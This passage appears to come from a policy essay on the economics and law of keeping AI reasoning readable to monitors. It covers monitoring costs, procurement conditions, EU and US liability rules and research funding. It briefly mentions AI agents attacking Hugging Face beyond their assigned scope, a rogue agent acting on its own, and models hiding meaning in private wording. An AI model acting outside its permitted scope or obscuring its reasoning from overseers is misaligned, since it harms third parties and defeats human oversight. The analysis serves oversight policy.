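OpenAI took on a large monitoring cost without a law requiring it. When it released Astra, it added monitoring to all external work in which the model uses tools, "with significant compute cost", according to its safety overview. OpenAI gave no figure, but list prices allow a rough estimate. Reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one, so a monitor priced like Astra would add 5 cents for reading 5,000 tokens of reasoning that cost 25 cents to write. That 20% happens to match the overhead Constantin reported for OpenAI's monitoring after the Hugging Face attack. Using a cheaper model as the monitor would lower the estimate, but the monitor would also have to read the agent's actions, which would raise it.

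If half of our developer's computing went to tool-using work and monitoring added 20% to the cost of that work, monitoring would cost $1 billion a year. That is twice what the developer would save by dropping readable reasoning, so a company that spends this much on monitoring is unlikely to give up its best evidence to save 5% on computing. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of its monitoring spending depends on readable reasoning, and OpenAI describes monitoring as an additional layer of protection, with the model's own good behaviour as the main one.

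Monitoring also makes long reasoning more expensive. Cutting 5,000 tokens to 1,000 saves 20 cents on generating the text and another 4 cents on having a monitor read it, so a developer that monitors everything has a slightly stronger reason to shorten the text.

### Government buyers

A government could refuse to use a model for sensitive work, such as deciding benefit claims or planning military operations, unless the model scored well enough on monitorability tests. It could also require the supplier to keep the raw reasoning for several years and hand it over after an incident.

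Storing the reasoning text is very cheap. At about four characters per token, a million tasks with 5,000 tokens each fill about 20 gigabytes. Ordinary cloud storage for this costs a few dollars a year, compared with $250,000 to generate the text, although security would cost more. The contract would have to specify raw reasoning, because summaries can have many gaps, as did the ones OpenAI gave Astra's outside testers.

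Governments already attach conditions to the models they buy. A US executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. If an agency cancels a contract because a supplier broke these terms, the supplier must pay for the model's removal. The order doesn't mention how a model reasons, but a similar clause could. Public bodies that use high-risk AI will also have to keep logs under the EU AI Act, though the logs need not include reasoning.

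Government buyers alone are probably too small a market to change a developer's main product. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. By the end of that year OpenAI's sales were running at about $20 billion a year, so the full $200 million would have been 1% of a year's sales. OpenAI and Anthropic offered civilian agencies a year's access for $1. Those prices suggest that the companies value government customers for more than the immediate revenue, which gives the government somewhat more influence than its spending alone would.

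If our developer lost $200 million of sales by dropping readable reasoning, it would also avoid the computing costs of those sales, so its net loss would be $100 million. The purchasing condition would offset only a 1% saving on computing. To offset the full 5% saving, buyers who insist on readable reasoning would have to account for 5% of the developer's sales. Governments might reach that share together with banks, hospitals and insurers if those buyers adopted the same condition.

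Even then, the developer could keep one readable model for these customers and sell an unreadable one to everyone else, losing no sales and still making most of the savings. The condition also wouldn't cover models that a company uses only internally. A buyer could insist that it cover all of a supplier's models, but a buyer that accounts for 1% of sales would have little leverage.

Purchasing rules are more useful for keeping a readable product on the market. Governments could pay the extra 20 cents a task, and developers would keep the skills and tools to build readable models in case they needed those models again.

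### A presumption against the developer

Someone harmed by an AI model may be unable to prove what went wrong inside it. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), addresses this by requiring courts to presume certain facts. It counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so it presumably doesn't cover the version of Astra released in September.

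Suppose an AI agent that manages a family's computer deletes the only copies of their photographs. The family must normally prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the loss. If they present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and can require it in a form that is easy to understand. The court can also protect trade secrets in that evidence. If the developer refuses to disclose it, the court must presume that the agent was defective unless the developer proves otherwise.

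This helps the family if the developer kept the agent's chain of thought, but the duty to disclose covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". If the agent reasoned only in internal numbers, the developer has no text to withhold, so the presumption that applies when a defendant refuses to disclose evidence doesn't apply.

The court must also presume a defect, or its role in the damage, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the family shows that it was likely. The developer then has to disprove it, which would be harder without readable records. This gives the developer a reason to keep them.

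The directive also exempts a company from liability if it proves that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time was not enough to discover the defect. A developer might argue that nobody could have found the fault because the model's reasoning was unreadable. The family could reply that the developer chose that design, and that a readable version would have revealed the fault. If courts accepted the developer's argument, unreadable reasoning would give developers a legal advantage.

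Many of the accidents that worry researchers fall outside the directive. It compensates only individuals, for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they don't use purely for work. Hugging Face, as a company, could not have claimed compensation under it, and it doesn't cover a model that a developer runs only in its American offices. National governments can't fill the gaps by making the directive's rules stricter. The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for legislation, prompted partly by recent incidents that raised the question of who pays for harm during testing.

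Courts also presume a product defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. If the EU ever required developers to keep reasoning readable, a developer that broke the rule would therefore be at a disadvantage from the start in many lawsuits, in addition to facing any fine.

### What the American bills would add

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, but victims of a rogue agent may be unable to win them under American law. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish for an agent acting on its own. It is also unclear whether the developer or the business using the model would be responsible. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime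 if a human did it, yet no one would be liable.

The SAFE AI Act, one of the three federal proposals, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. This would seem to cover Hugging Face's losses. The act could also make a model's reasoning valuable as evidence, because the chain of thought may show whether an agent was following a user's instructions or acting on its own. The clause assigns responsibility, but victims would presumably still have to prove that a particular company's model harmed them. The EU's presumptions address that problem, so the two approaches would work well together.

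Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act goes further and would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, Stanciuc reports. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a narrower bill that would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking capabilities.

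### Why a company might want fewer records

Liability can also encourage a developer to avoid readable reasoning, because the text may help the other side in a lawsuit. For example, a lawyer for Hugging Face could use the agents' written admissions that the attack was out of scope.

Suppose our developer faces a 5% chance each year of an accident that causes $5 billion of damage for which victims can sue. How often victims win depends on the records and the law. The percentages below are invented to illustrate how a presumption can reverse the incentive.

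| Situation | Victims' chance of winning | Developer's expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Readable records | 40% | $100 million |
| No records, no presumption | 20% | $50 million |
| No records, presumption against the developer | 80% | $200 million |

Without a presumption, the developer saves $50 million a year by having no records, on top of the $500 million it saves on computing. With one, having no records costs it an extra $100 million, which again offsets a saving of about 1% of its computing. The possible damage would have to be $25 billion to offset the full 5% saving. Beyond some size, a larger disaster would add nothing to the incentive to keep records, because a company can't pay more than it has.

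Some researchers think developers shouldn't be afraid of keeping records. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) uses cases from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that transparency reduces the liability of responsible developers. *Liability Rules and Standards*, from NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, notes that companies facing lawsuits can benefit from information about defensible processes. This is convincing for records such as test reports, which a careful company can expect to show that it was careful. A chain of thought is riskier because the company can't know in advance what the model will write.

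Under EU rules, AI logs could be deleted long before a victim's time to sue runs out. The AI Act sets a minimum of six months for keeping logs, while victims have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and generally up to ten years in total. US courts can penalise a company that destroys electronic records it should have saved for a lawsuit, but that doesn't help if the model never wrote out its reasoning.

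A better rule would require developers of agents to keep readable reasoning for as long as victims can sue, and would apply the presumption whenever that reasoning is missing, whether the developer deleted it or never produced it. Liability without fault would also help because evidence of carelessness would matter less, though the developer would still have some reason to avoid evidence that its model caused the harm.

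Lawmakers could also reward good records. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes offering companies immunity from liability in return for outside audits and disclosure. Immunity might make a company more open, but it would leave victims without compensation and weaken the company's reason to prevent accidents. Letting courts count readable reasoning in the developer's favour would be safer. A model state law from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on AI risk, lists human control mechanisms, security protocols and testing before release among the factors for deciding whether an AI model is defective. A court could reasonably treat readable reasoning as part of human control.

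### Paying to lower the tax

Research can reduce how much developers would save by giving up human-readable reasoning. Governments have good reason to fund this research, because a company that funded it would give much of the benefit to its rivals, who can use any published results.

Funding for government-led AI safety research has been small compared with what developers spend on computing. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, offering more than £15 million for research on keeping AI safe and under control. The same month, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a programme on interpretability (understanding models' internal workings) and control, but the plan did not set a budget.

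A small reduction in the tax would quickly repay the cost of such a programme. Five developers like ours would together spend $50 billion a year on computing. If the Alignment Project's original £15 million (about $20 million) lowered the tax by 0.04 percentage points for all five, they would save that much in a year. Cutting the tax from 5% to 4% would save them $500 million a year.

ThinkPrune's results and Bakker and Anwar's repairs suggest that reductions are possible, at least in small models. A second model could also paraphrase the reasoning during training, before the first model continues from it. The first model then couldn't rely on private meanings in its exact wording, though it could still leave things out. The paraphrasing would make training more expensive, but customers would not have to wait for it.

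Leading developers need to know whether any of this works on long tasks. The models that Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested could not complete such tasks reliably. A public programme could pay for computing time to run larger open-weight models, and could require access to a developer's internal models for any joint project.

Research on reading models' internal states could give developers a replacement for the chain of thought, but if it produces tools that only seem to work, developers may give up readable reasoning too early. In the game with five firms, a firm that believed new tools had halved its private loss would have more reason to drop readable reasoning, whether or not the tools would catch a dangerous plan. Funders should therefore pay for independent tests as well as for the tools themselves, including tests on misbehaviour that the tools' inventors have not seen.

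Grants are also slow. Results from the models available at the start of a two-year project might barely apply to those on sale at the end, so researchers would need access to new models throughout.
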